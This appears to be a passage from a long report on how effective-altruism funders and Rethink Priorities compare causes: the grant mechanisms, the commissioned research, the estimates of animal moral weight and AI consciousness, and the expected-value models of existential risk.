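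Most of the winning essays gave reasons to expect AI to arrive later or to fear it less. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for paying for them, since it was already a leading funder of work on the danger from AI. But the prizes do not show that anybody changed a budget, and people with short timelines have so far predicted AI progress more accurately than the bond market.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

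The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks several *recommenders* to study the same applications, rather than first dividing its money among causes or worldviews. For each organization, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows. A computer program then allocates the money in small amounts, taking the recommenders in turn. Each amount goes to the organization where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good, given what the organization has already received from all the recommenders.

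In this invented example, Ann and Ben each have $300,000 and give it away in steps of $100,000. The marks are for the first, second and third $100,000 that an organization receives.

| Organization | Ann's marks | Ben's marks | Grant if they take turns | Grant if they average their marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 1, 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Y | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 2 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
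| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 | $300,000 | $200,000 |

Ann gives to X twice, then to Y once because her mark for X has dropped to 2. Ben gives to Z every time. Z ends up with half the money, although Ann thinks it is worthless. If they had averaged their marks, Z would have lost $100,000 to Y, which neither of them is excited about.

The fund's designers wanted this effect because they preferred projects that at least one person strongly believes in to projects that everybody finds acceptable. However, one recommender's mistake can get a project funded despite all the others' doubts. To limit this risk, recommenders discuss the applications and can revise their curves. The donors also draw curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each recommender controls, and make the final decision.

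In 2025 the fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organizations. An outside count, based on the organizations' websites, divided it roughly as follows:

| Cause | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | Under 1% |
| Everything else, including fertility, longevity and forecasting | $2.1 million | 6% |

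Some organizations work on more than one cause, so the true figure for AI could be between $28.2 million and $30.6 million. In earlier years the fund had apparently spread its money more widely and given more to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

This split is the sum of many judgments about particular organizations, so nobody had to rank AI above biosecurity to produce it. In that respect the procedure is a form of cross-cause prioritization, but it is not neutral between causes. The fund exists to secure humanity's future, so bednets and hen welfare have little chance of funding, and recommenders who know AI best will tend to find more promising organizations in that field.

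### Coefficient Giving's research in 2026

Open Philanthropy had about seven people researching priorities in global health, five in catastrophic risks and two in farm animal welfare, according to an outside estimate from early 2025. It also bought research on animals' moral weight from Rethink Priorities.

Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, the best-known researchers on the AI side, all left during 2025. Berger was sorry to see them go, but took it as a good sign that other organizations could now host such work. He still wanted researchers of his own, because a good theoretical paper on how to use AI for safety research falls far short of a plan for funding it. He called rebuilding an AI research team a "potential priority" for 2026. Claire Zabel was also assembling a team to identify projects that would be useful if very powerful AI is only a few years away.

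In global health, Coefficient Giving has begun to pay outsiders to develop new areas. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) invited people to propose funds that would each tackle one neglected problem under a single manager. Successful applicants can get $200,000 to $10 million to develop the idea over up to two years, or $10 million to more than $50 million to start making grants. The staff favor problems that could absorb at least $100 million from other donors, so a small but very cost-effective idea may lose to a larger one.

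The global health staff are also studying what transformative AI would mean for their own grants, and have asked outside researchers for proposals on the subject. Berger wrote that some decisions between worldviews were still zero-sum. But nearly every fund had a larger budget in 2026, and he wanted the staff to focus less on such trade-offs and more on finding people to take charge of whole problems.

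## Rethink Priorities as a research contractor

Staff at a large funder come across more questions than they have time to study. Rethink Priorities has studied such questions for funders, including whether high blood pressure deserves a program of its own and whether people who fish with free mosquito nets are harming fisheries. In *commissioned research* like this, a client, usually a funder, pays for a study to inform a decision it faces.

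When Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018, they mostly published research and hoped somebody would use it. Five years later, the organization called this its biggest early mistake, because it had no plan for how each project would influence anyone. A paying client solves part of that problem, since the client wants the answer before the work begins.

### Who pays

Rethink Priorities grew from its two founders to 72 permanent staff by the end of 2023, then shrank to 61 a year later. In roughly its first five years, it spent about $14 million on 150 to 160 person-years of work, or around $90,000 per person-year. Its research departments cover animal welfare, global health and development, surveys, and "worldview investigations," in which philosophers and modelers compare causes. Another team handles administration for outside projects.

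The accounts in Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report* (2025) divide its income as follows:

| Income | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations and grants | $18.97 million | $18.02 million |
| Fees, mainly for research | $1.69 million | $1.91 million |
| Bank interest | $0.23 million | $0.64 million |
| Other | Under $0.01 million | $0.03 million |
| Total | $20.90 million | $20.60 million |

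Fees made up only 9 percent of Rethink Priorities' income in 2024, but funders can also use grants to pay for research on subjects they choose. Open Philanthropy paid $418,500 under a contract for research on possible new areas for its health giving, and it made a $2.1 million grant to support the research programs of several departments. Of the money from donations and grants in 2024, $16.5 million came with restrictions on its use and $1.5 million did not.

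The totals also include money for outside projects that Rethink Priorities administers. At the end of 2024, these projects held $6.6 million of the organization's $10.4 million in restricted funds, so the research departments had much less money than the totals suggest.

### From a brief to a report

The global health team, then ten people, published an account of its process. A project usually starts with a brief from the client. The researchers discuss it with the client, list what could go wrong, and send rough first impressions within a week. They then read the existing studies, interview experts, and often estimate how large the problem is and what it would cost to reduce it. The client comments on a first draft in about the third week and gets the final draft in about the fifth. On average, two people each spend 60 percent of their time on a report for five weeks, which equals six weeks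 of one person's work.

A manager reviews the drafts, usually about two days before they are due, and often a second manager does as well. The client and the researchers can both influence the work at several points. When one client asked how much philanthropists spent on a problem, the team suggested counting other spending too, because it could change the decision.

GiveWell asked Rethink Priorities for a report on whether its top charities might be saving the same lives each year. A malaria program might save the same frail child two years in a row and count two lives. A child saved from malaria might also soon die of something else. According to Rethink Priorities' *GHD Impact Update* (2024), the team studied both possibilities, and GiveWell cited its report in a public article on the problem. After a brief review of the evidence, including this report, GiveWell became more confident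 that its estimates of lives saved were no more than about 10 percent too high.

A 10 percent overstatement would raise the cost of saving a life from $5,000 to $5,500, so the donor's million dollars would buy nets that save about 182 children instead of 200. That difference matters to GiveWell, which compares health charities with one another, but it is far too small to settle the choice between children, hens and AI research.

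### The client's question

The main weakness of commissioned research is that the client chooses the question, and has usually chosen the cause before the work starts. The researchers can widen the brief a little, but if a foundation asks which disease to work on next, they will compare diseases with each other and not with other causes.

Much of the commissioned work also stays private. When the health team described its process, it had published four of its first 23 commissioned reports and intended to publish 13 more. It did not plan to publish the other six, because the client had not given permission or because few people would want to read them. The survey team ran 31 surveys and analyses in 2024, mostly for private clients, and Rethink Priorities said it almost never publishes such work. Even when a client is happy to share the results, preparing them for the public takes unpaid time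 that the researchers could spend on the next commission.

Internal review is a limited check on private reports. When a commenter asked the health team how it guards against bias in choosing studies and experts, one researcher replied that internal reviewers would probably miss a bad choice unless they happened to know the field. The researcher also thought that for most reports an audit lasting more than a few days wouldn't be worth the time. That may be right for a five-week report, but a funder could base a grant of several million dollars on it. The team normally shows the client its list of experts, partly so that they don't both contact the same person, but this could also let a client who favors a particular answer influence the list.

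Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the organization's influence. In 2024 someone asked the worldview team how much Open Philanthropy followed its advice, given that the team's research had favored animals while Open Philanthropy was tightening its criteria for animal grants. The team said several people at Open Philanthropy had praised its work, but it could not comment on the funder's internal decisions.

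Rethink Priorities has several replies to these worries. Its researchers say how certain they are of each claim and where it came from, and on divisive subjects they try to interview experts who disagree. It has also looked for more clients. Open Philanthropy had commissioned most of the health team's early reports, but of nine reports listed for the first half of 2024, six were for GiveWell and one was for Open Philanthropy. This client base was less diverse than it looks, because Open Philanthropy was also a large donor to the charities GiveWell recommends. The clients in 2025 were more varied and included the Gates Foundation, the Packard Foundation and the Alaska branch of The Nature Conservancy.

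Another reason for the organization to work for traditional foundations is that they have more room to improve. Suppose one foundation gives away $100 million and does 1 unit of good per dollar, and another gives away $10 million and does 10 units per dollar. Advice that raises the first to 2 units per dollar adds 100 million units of good, while advice that raises the second to 11 adds only 10 million. The argument is sound if the first foundation is as willing to take advice as the second, which is doubtful if it chose its causes for reasons other than how much good they do.

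The best protection is money that no client controls. The health team spends only 5 to 10 percent of its time on its own questions and hopes to reach 20 percent in 2026. Open Philanthropy, the team's main early client, is helping to pay for research it did not request. It agreed to match up to $400,000 in unrestricted donations to the team, according to Rethink Priorities' 2025 review.

### When large funders changed course

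In 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of Rethink Priorities' work on these animals over the previous 18 months. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but no funder made the same commitment for the work on shrimp or wild animals. Open Philanthropy continued to fund the organization's other work on farmed animals.

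Research that compares causes had a similar funding problem. In late 2024, Rethink Priorities said large funders were "backing off" from its more exploratory work. The organization often had to pay for the worldview team's research itself. One donor's unrestricted gift had let the team choose its own questions.

The shortage was still visible in the reserves for September 2025:

| Department | Restricted funds held | Estimated 2025 spending | How long the funds would last |
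|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | $1,265,000 | $1,035,000 | About 15 months |
| Worldview investigations | $445,000 | $825,000 | About 6 months |

Rethink Priorities aims to have at least 12 months of funding for every department. The health team, which has paying clients, had met that target, while the team that compares causes had about half of what it needed. The worldview team said it could use up to $2 million more by the end of 2026, including $825,000 for cross-cause prioritization.

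Donors keep some influence even over unrestricted money. The organization expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrates through the end of 2026, all from gifts made for that purpose. It planned to add no unrestricted money, partly because it had little and partly because several of the main donors of that money preferred other uses.

### Surveys, a think tank and new AI projects

Rethink Priorities has worked on AI in several ways, often by helping to set up other organizations. Its survey team polled a representative sample of Americans in or shortly before 2023. Most respondents were cautious about AI and favored federal regulation, but they thought other dangers, such as nuclear war, were more likely to cause human extinction. The team also tested messages for a British think tank and found that phrases like "securing a future for our children's children's children" could help win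 support for policies on existential risk. Such results can help a campaign, but a donor can't use them to estimate how large the risk is.

The organization's AI governance team studied the chips used to train AI, Chinese policy, American regulation, and how AI companies govern themselves. The team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that writes long research papers and quick briefings for officials. When Davis became sole chief executive, Wildeford stayed on to work on AI, partly as an adviser to the institute.

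The institute accepts no money from companies, which protects it from the influence of the businesses it studies, but it still relies on philanthropists. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million and then another $828,000 in April 2024.

In 2025 Rethink Priorities planned to make the institute fully separate in 2026. The two had different administrative needs, and both expected to achieve more apart. The change is large for Rethink Priorities, because AI work, including the institute's, made up 38 percent of its $10.3 million in spending in 2024.

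Another team tried to start new projects to reduce existential risk, mostly from AI. According to Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, the team began with hundreds of ideas and compared them on possible impact, cost, potential for harm, neglectedness and how easy they would be to try out. It then looked for founders and helped them find seed money. This method was close to Charity Entrepreneurship's, but applied to the cause that group had declined to take on. By early 2024, the team's members had moved their work outside the core organization, as the governance researchers had.

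Rethink Priorities also acts as a *fiscal sponsor*. It receives donations for a project and handles its hiring and payroll, so the founders do not have to set up a charity first. In 2023 it supported 11 outside groups that together spent $5.1 million. The AI projects it has sponsored include Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. The projects pay fees and produce their own results, but some of them might have started later, or not at all, without the help.

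Members of the worldview team disagree about how much of this work donors should support. In the 2024 discussion, one said they had concluded from the team's models that preventing extinction was not the best way to improve the long-term future, and that AI policy work other than safety was probably better. Another still preferred to help "chickens and children" but was glad that others worked on AI governance.

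### Could an AI system be conscious?

One donor paid the organization to estimate the probability that AI systems are conscious, meaning that they have experiences. If they do, their welfare could become another cause to compare with helping children and hens. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 views of what consciousness requires.

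The model starts with 206 indicators, such as having an internal model of oneself or consisting mainly of carbon compounds. Experts estimate the probability that the system has each one. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, including intelligence and similarity to living things, whose weights differ between views. The researchers set the starting probability of consciousness at one in six, raised or lowered it based on the evidence under each view, and averaged the results. They gave more weight to the views that a group of 13 experts found more plausible.

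| System | Median probability of consciousness |
|---|---|
| Humans | 85% |
| Chickens | 49% |
| Language models from 2024 | 8% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.6% |

Shiller and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that language models have an 8 percent chance of being conscious, because the result depends heavily on the starting figure. They started at one in six, or odds of 1 to 5, and ended at 8 percent, or odds of about 1 to 11.5, so the evidence multiplied the odds by 0.43. Someone who started at 50 percent and applied the same factor would end at about 30 percent. The researchers are more confident in the order of the four systems and in the direction of the evidence, which counted against consciousness in language models, but much less strongly than it did for ELIZA.

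The average also hides a large disagreement. The median for language models was 57 percent on the view that consciousness comes from complex thinking, and 2 percent on the view that it depends on similarity to living things. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes this to theories of consciousness describing systems at different levels, some of which depend on the physical material. More data about what AI systems can do will not settle the disagreement.

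The model has other weaknesses. It treats related indicators as separate evidence, so it may count the same ability twice. Only two experts completed the survey on chickens. The 85 percent figure for humans, who are certainly conscious, suggests that some of the indicators are poor. The published results leave out the reasoning models that came after the 2024 systems, though *The Economist* used the same model with newer data in August 2026.

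The project led to a new AI Cognition Initiative at Rethink Priorities. Funding may become easier to find, since by the end of 2025 Good Ventures seemed open to supporting work on digital minds.

### Plans for 2026

After moving its earlier AI teams out, Rethink Priorities planned a new AI Strategy team for 2026. It said plenty of AI work remained outside the Washington policy questions that the institute concentrates on. According to its job advertisement *AI Strategy Team Lead*, the team would look for neglected ways to reduce existential risk and help start new projects. Rethink Priorities wanted $270,000 for a basic version of the team or $525,000 for a full one, but in September 2025 it had only $15,000 set aside.

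For all of 2026, it budgeted $7.5 million for its core work if it did not grow, and judged that it could use at least $9.3 million well. The budget excludes the institute and the sponsored projects. Davis expected many large new donors to start looking for effective charities that year, and wanted to have comparisons of animal welfare, global health and long-term causes ready for them.

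## Comparing the welfare of different species

To compare animal welfare with global health, Davis needed a *moral weight* for each species, meaning how much a unit of its welfare counts relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project tried to estimate these weights for 11 farmed species. The project ran from May 2021 to February 2023, according to the philosopher Bob Fischer in *New Open Access Book*.

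### Range, lifespan and sentience

A being's *welfare range* is the distance between the best and worst states it can experience at any one time. If pigs have half the welfare range of humans, their best and worst moments are half as intense as those of humans. The researchers set the best human state at the ordinary welfare of an average person in full health, which is well short of ecstasy. That ties the scale to a year of healthy human life, a unit that many health funders already use.

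A welfare range doesn't account for lifespan. If an animal has half a human's welfare range and lives for 10 years, while a human lives for 80, the animal can have a sixteenth as much welfare over its whole life. The donor with the million dollars can ignore this because they are comparing a year out of a cage for a hen with a year of life for a child, not whole lives.

Range is also separate from *sentience*, the capacity to have feelings. If an animal has a one-in-three chance of being sentient, and would have a range of 0.3 if it were, its expected range is 0.1. Rethink Priorities' published figures already include this discount, so a donor who doubts that shrimp are sentient would count that doubt twice by discounting the figures in full again.

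### From traits to a number

Because nobody can measure how much a salmon suffers, the researchers looked for traits that might go with intense feelings. Their theory was that pleasure and pain help animals learn, weigh options and notice what matters. They reviewed studies of more than 90 traits, including parental care and *reversal learning*, the ability to drop a habit that is no longer rewarded.

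Laura Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the team turned the traits into numbers:

1. Reviewers judged whether each species has each trait. "Likely yes" meant a probability of 75 to 100 percent, "lean yes" 50 to 75 percent, and so on down. If they found no research, they wrote "unknown," which counted as zero.
2. A computer used these probabilities to draw 10,000 possible sets of traits for each species. A trait counted five times as much if the team was confident that it matters.
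3. Eight models compared the animal's total with a human's, on the assumption that humans have every trait.
4. The team allowed for a 28 percent chance that an animal's range depends on how fast its eyes can follow a flickering light, a possible sign of how many moments it experiences per second.
5. They multiplied each result by the probability that the animal is sentient.
6. They combined the eight models with a ninth based on neuron counts, giving all nine equal weight.

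The models can produce very different estimates. If an animal scores 60 points and a human scores 100, a model that divides the animal's total by the human's gives a welfare range of 0.6, while one that cubes both totals first gives 0.22.

The team based its estimates of the probability of sentience on earlier guesses by three colleagues. It raised a guess if the animal showed more of the relevant traits than unconscious processes in humans do, and lowered it if the animal showed fewer. The resulting medians were 90 percent for chickens, 42 percent for bees and 33 percent for salmon.

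Rethink Priorities published the resulting estimates in 2023, on a scale where a human's range is 1. Five of the 11 species appear here.

| Species | Median | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The spread is enormous. On these figures a shrimp might feel nothing, or might feel more intensely than a person.

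Bees rank above salmon, which the researchers found implausible. They kept the result because the two ranges overlap heavily and they knew of no principled way to change it. A commenter pointed out a likely cause, which is that the colleagues' earlier guesses had not covered salmon, so the team used the guess for crabs. Dividing each median by the median probability of sentience gives about 0.17 for both animals, so nearly all of the gap comes from the probability of sentience rather than from intensity of feeling.

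The team called its numbers placeholders, and its considered opinions differ from the table. Assuming that the animals are sentient and that only pleasure and pain matter, it was 65 percent confident that humans, pigs, chickens, carp and salmon have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of one another. It was 70 percent confident that none of the four animals has more than double the range of another. But dividing the table's figures by each animal's probability of sentience gives pigs about three times the range of salmon. The researchers suspected that fish score lower largely because fewer people have studied them.

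### Hen-years and human years

In the team's worked example, a caged hen is on average halfway from neutral to the worst state she can experience, and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. If hens and humans can both feel as bad as they can feel good, then:

human years gained per hen-year = welfare range × (0.50 − 0.25)

At the median welfare range of 0.332, a year out of a cage for one hen is worth 0.083 healthy human years, so 12 of these hen-years are worth one healthy human year. The donor's million dollars could get a million hens out of cages for a year each, or buy bednets that add 10,000 years of human life.

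| Hen's welfare range | Hen-years equal to one human year | Value of the hen campaign, in human years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (5th percentile) | 2,000 | 500 |
| 0.332 (median) | 12 | 83,000 |
| 0.869 (95th percentile) | 4.6 | 217,000 |

Helping the hens does eight times as much good as the other option at the median estimate of their welfare range, but only one-twentieth as much at the low end. The two options do equal good at a welfare range of 0.04.

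The conversion also depends on where the neutral point lies. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* works through the same kind of example and gets half the value, because it adopts the convention in health statistics that no human state is worse than death. But if a hen can feel nine times as bad as she can feel good, a year out of a cage is worth 1.8 times the value in the table, even though her welfare range is the same.

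### Is pleasure all that counts?

The project assumes *hedonism*, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. Many people think that friendship, knowledge and achievement also matter, and that hens have little or none of these. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on any plausible theory, so a different theory would probably change the comparison by less than a factor of ten.

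The researchers call a tenfold change modest, but it is enough to reverse the donor's choice. Dividing the median by ten gives a hen a welfare range of 0.033, just under the break-even point. Fischer told one critic that hen campaigns would look very good in many calculations even after a hundredfold discount. That is wrong at the donor's invented prices, but right if the campaigns are as cheap as Karnofsky estimated in 2016, because they would then still beat bednets by about 33 to 1.

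The other main assumption is *unitarianism*, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Fischer considers the alternative very hard to defend, but he accepts that someone who holds it could reasonably apply a further discount to the estimates for animals.

### Neurons, missing studies and the burden of proof

Some critics would rather use neuron counts, which give small animals much lower weights. Fischer's team replied that there are many reasons to doubt that neuron counts measure feeling, and that some ways of using them would raise the figures for invertebrates. It regarded the one-ninth weight it gave neuron counts as a compromise with people who trust them more. Brobin (2026) criticizes the project in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* but shares this doubt, since many neurons may serve thinking rather than feeling. In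 a comment on that post, Vasco Grilo wrote that the project's later estimates roughly follow neuron counts raised to the power 0.188. On that curve, an animal with a thousandth of a human's neurons has about 27 percent of a human's welfare range.

Brobin mainly criticizes the list of traits. The list records only whether a species has a trait, so shrimp and bonobos both count as social, although bonobos' social lives are far more complex. He also suspects that a list of 5,000 traits would favor cognitively sophisticated animals, because they probably have many more narrow abilities. The team had admitted in 2023 that its traits were coarse, but it saw no way to grade something like parental care without building in a bias toward humans.

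Others noticed that the reviewers had found few traits that animals definitely lack, which could make the estimates too high. The team thought this might justify a discount of 25 to 50 percent, but not 90 percent. It also pointed out that "unknown" counted as zero, which lowers the estimates.

Carl Shulman objected to the choice of unit, a problem Open Philanthropy had described in 2018. In hen units, even a 1 percent chance that a hen's welfare range is a millionth of a human's makes a person worth about 10,000 hens, while in human units that chance hardly matters. Shulman thought Rethink Priorities had largely settled its conclusion in advance by fixing the human range at 1. Fischer replied that under other hypotheses simpler animals feel more intensely, perhaps because they have less intelligence to guide them. He did not want the answer to depend on whichever unlikely hypothesis involves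 the largest difference between species. He conceded that the choice of unit was a serious concern and promised to think more about it.

In June 2026 Fischer accepted all the limitations Brobin had raised and called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He wrote that they make sense to someone who already expects small differences between species under hedonism and thinks that anyone who proposes a large difference has to justify it. Fischer starts from that assumption of similarity, whereas Shulman starts from the huge differences in brain size and wants a reason to ignore them. This is their real disagreement, and the evidence is so thin that their conclusions depend mostly on where they start.

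### Should Open Philanthropy have moved its money?

In 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum used the project's results to argue that Open Philanthropy should gradually move most of its funding for near-term causes to animal welfare, which had received an average of 17 percent of that funding. The writer estimated that cage-free campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. On that estimate, the campaigns would still be about ten times as cost-effective if pleasure and pain made up only 1 percent of human welfare, or if a human's welfare counted 100 times as much as a hen's.

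Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for global health and wellbeing, answered that her team estimated the gap to be no more than tenfold, which she considered well inside the margin of error. The team gave animals lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities did, based partly on older work by Luke Muehlhauser. It also thought the next grant for farm animals would do about a fifth as much good per dollar as the average campaign in the analysis behind the claim, because funders had already taken many of the best opportunities.

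Oehlsen also calculated that the thousandfold claim equates 0.85 hen-years of better conditions with a whole year of human life. Rethink Priorities' median alone cannot produce that figure, because if ranges are symmetrical, moving a hen from the worst state she can experience to the best for an entire year is worth only 0.66 human years. The claim therefore depends on hens suffering far more deeply than symmetrical ranges allow, and Oehlsen objected that the analysis implied a much wider range than her team's.

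With 12 hen-years to a human year, as in the worked example, the advantage falls from 1,000 to about 70. Her correction for weaker opportunities reduces it to 14. So a person can accept Rethink Priorities' median for hens and still get a result close to Open Philanthropy's factor of ten. The result depends at least as much on how much better off a hen is without a cage as on its moral weight, and the Moral Weight Project did not try to measure that improvement.

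Oehlsen declined to give her team's numbers because they were so uncertain, which left outsiders unable to check them. She was also unsure whether Open Philanthropy should try to equalize returns between animals and people or keep dividing its money by worldview. If it kept dividing by worldview, even a perfect estimate of moral weight might not change its funding much.

A year later, the same writer noted in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* that most of the critics still favored animals for the next dollar. Shulman favored them because so few other funders support that work. Another critic preferred neuron counts to Rethink Priorities' method, but agreed that they still put animal charities about ten times ahead. This is decent support for giving animal charities somewhat more, but whether to give them most of the money also depends on how quickly the good opportunities run out.

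### Later revisions

Fischer and his colleagues turned the project into a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (Oxford University Press, 2024). The book's mean estimates are 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens and 0.27 for shrimp, and its website describes the results as "tentative, proof-of-concept."

The shrimp figure is almost nine times the 2023 median but only 1.4 times the 2023 mean, which Duffy put at 0.19. The mean was much higher than the median because it includes a small chance that shrimp have a very large welfare range. A donor who maximizes expected value should use the mean. The choice of average makes a large difference for shrimp but hardly any for chickens, whose mean and median were both about 0.33.

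In the version that Brobin describes, one of three models gives every species the same welfare range. The team left such a model out in 2023 because people could accuse the team of biasing the results in favor of animals.

Donors who disagree with the moral weights can often enter their own. The weights are an input to Rethink Priorities' model for splitting a budget across causes, and its Donor Compass quiz has an advanced mode for people with detailed views about animals. Davis agreed with one user that the quiz would benefit from more options for low animal weights, but said the team had kept it simple after feedback from testers.

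Fischer doubts that the method can be extended to AI systems. Under hedonism, he sees no reason to think that any AI state is of the same kind as an animal's pleasure or pain, though the problem may be easier on other theories of welfare.

Better evidence about animals is possible but expensive. Researchers often judge sentience by eight criteria, and Fischer thinks funders should expect to pay at least $100,000 to investigate a single criterion in one species. The behavioral tests could cost three to five times as much.

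## Does expected value favour existential risk? Rethink Priorities' 2023 tests

Rethink Priorities could use its moral weights to compare hens with children. To add the donor's third option, AI safety research, it also had to put a value on the distant future. Its worldview team published a series of reports on this in the fall of 2023. In the introduction, *Causes and uncertainty*, Fischer and the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck said the team wanted to test two popular ideas. The first is that donors should maximize expected value, and the second is that anyone who does so will put existential risk ahead of every other cause.

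Fischer and Clatterbuck doubted the first idea partly because of what it implies. Suppose a stranger claims to have magical powers and offers you an astronomical reward tomorrow for your wallet today. According to the idea, if there is any chance that the stranger is telling the truth, you should accept the offer as long as the reward is large enough.

### One model for three causes

To test the second idea, Rethink Priorities built an online tool, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. It measured every project in the equivalent of years of healthy human life gained per $1,000. Bednets score about 19.

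| Type of project | Main inputs |
|---|---|
| Global health | Published estimates for existing charities, from GiveWell and others, with a range around each |
| Animal welfare | Number of farmed animals, share affected, improvement in their lives, cost, moral weight |
| Existential risk | Chance of any effect, chance of backfiring, share of the yearly risk removed, cost, later risks, future population |

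Users enter a range for each input instead of a single number. The computer then runs 150,000 simulations, drawing one value from every range each time, and reports the average result and the spread.

The simulations also account for the chance of failure. If a campaign has a 30 percent chance of failing, 30 percent of the runs show no benefit. Reducing the benefit by 30 percent in every run would give the same average, but it would hide how often the money achieves nothing.

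A second part of the tool estimates the value of research. Suppose a study has a 10 percent chance of moving $10 million from a program that gains 20 healthy years per $1,000 to one that gains 30. The move would add 100,000 healthy years, so the study would add 10,000 on average. If the study costs $200,000, that money could have gained 4,000 healthy years in the original program, so the net gain is 6,000 years.

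### An AI safety project on the default settings

One of the model's ready-made examples was an AI safety "megaproject" costing at least $8 billion. The team gave it a 3 percent chance of success, so it has no effect in most runs of the model. They also gave AI projects a real chance of backfiring and causing an extinction that would not have happened otherwise. If a backfire does as much harm as a success does good, each percentage point of backfire risk cancels a third of this project's expected benefit.

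The team assumed that a project changes the risk for only a few decades. Even a successful project makes no difference in a run of the model where no catastrophe was coming, or where one happens anyway. When a project saves humanity, the model counts the years people live afterwards, by default only those on Earth in the next thousand years.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated that the megaproject would cut existential risk over the next century by about 0.6 percent, at a cost of $8 billion to $20 billion. If the project costs $14 billion and the risk would otherwise be 10 percent, it cuts the risk by 0.06 percentage points. With a constant population of eight billion over the next thousand years, the project gains 4.8 billion years of life on average, or about 340 per $1,000, which is 18 times as good as bednets. Counting only the next 150 years lowers the gain to about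 50 years of life per $1,000, and counting a million years raises it to 340,000.

The result depends most on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. If people spread at a steady speed in every direction, doubling that speed lets them reach eight times as many stars by a given date. By comparison, doubling the value of each life only doubles the total value.

When the team allowed for a long future, existential risk projects had by far the highest expected value under settings the team found plausible. But so few runs produced this value that 150,000 were not enough to measure it, and the average switched between positive and negative from one set of runs to the next. For example, a smaller AI project in the model reduced the risk by between 1 and 55 in a million. At the top of that range, it would prevent extinction in about eight of the 150,000 runs, and at the bottom,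 usually in none. The average became stable only after billions of runs.

### Counting only the next few generations

Some people argue that existential risk should come first even without counting the distant future, because extinction would kill everyone alive. Laura Duffy tested this by counting only the next 120 to 180 years. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) describes one of Duffy's scenarios, in which a project has a 20 percent chance of having any effect, and any effect has a 55 percent chance of being good. The project therefore has an 80 percent chance of doing nothing, an 11 percent chance of helping and a 9 percent chance of doing harm.

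Surveyed researchers typically thought an effective project lowers the risk by 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points per billion dollars. The table uses the top of that range for a good effect, a period of 150 years, and invented sizes for the bad effect.

| Size of a bad effect, compared with a good one | Average cut in risk per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 points | 132 |
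| Half as large | 0.0065 points | 78 |
| Equally large | 0.002 points | 24 |

In the last row, the project is barely better than bednets. Duffy found that bednets were roughly comparable to projects that cut the risk by less than 0.015 points per billion dollars. Even on the most favorable assumptions, existential risk work was only about a hundred times better than bednets. With Rethink Priorities' moral weights, cage-free campaigns did at least as well as existential risk work in every scenario the team considered plausible.

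### If the danger never passes

Most people who put existential risk first count the distant future, and many think the risk is high. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show that these two beliefs are in tension. If humanity faces a high risk every century, preventing one catastrophe probably only postpones humanity's end.

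Suppose that every year is equally valuable and that r is the chance of extinction each year. Humanity gets through the first year with probability 1 − r, the second with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these up gives:

expected future in years = (1 − r) / r

A one-in-five risk per century is about 0.223 percent a year, so the future is expected to last 448 years. At 0.01 percent a year, it is expected to last 9,999 years. Preventing a catastrophe that was certain to happen this year is therefore worth about 22 times less in the more dangerous world.

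Most projects reduce a risk by some proportion. If a project removes a fraction f of this year's extinction risk, r, it lowers the chance of extinction by f × r. Surviving the year is worth 1/r years, counting this one, so the project is worth f years. Removing all of this year's risk (f = 1) is therefore worth one year of the world as it is, whether the risk is high or low.

The usual response to this problem is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes as the view that risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through the present period. In an example by Arvo Muñoz Morán, a researcher on the team, the risk is 0.223 percent a year for a century and 0.01 percent a year after that, in a world that lasts at most 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the next five years is then worth 28.6 years of the present world, compared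 with 2.5 years if the risk stayed at 0.223 percent.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán also varied how quickly the value of each year grows. The table below shows some of his results for a more modest project, which lowers the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The last column converts these results into the most the project could cost and still match bednets at 19 healthy years per $1,000.

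| Risk | Value of each year | Worth of the project, in years of the present world | Cost at which it matches bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 0.0005 (about four hours) | $180 million |
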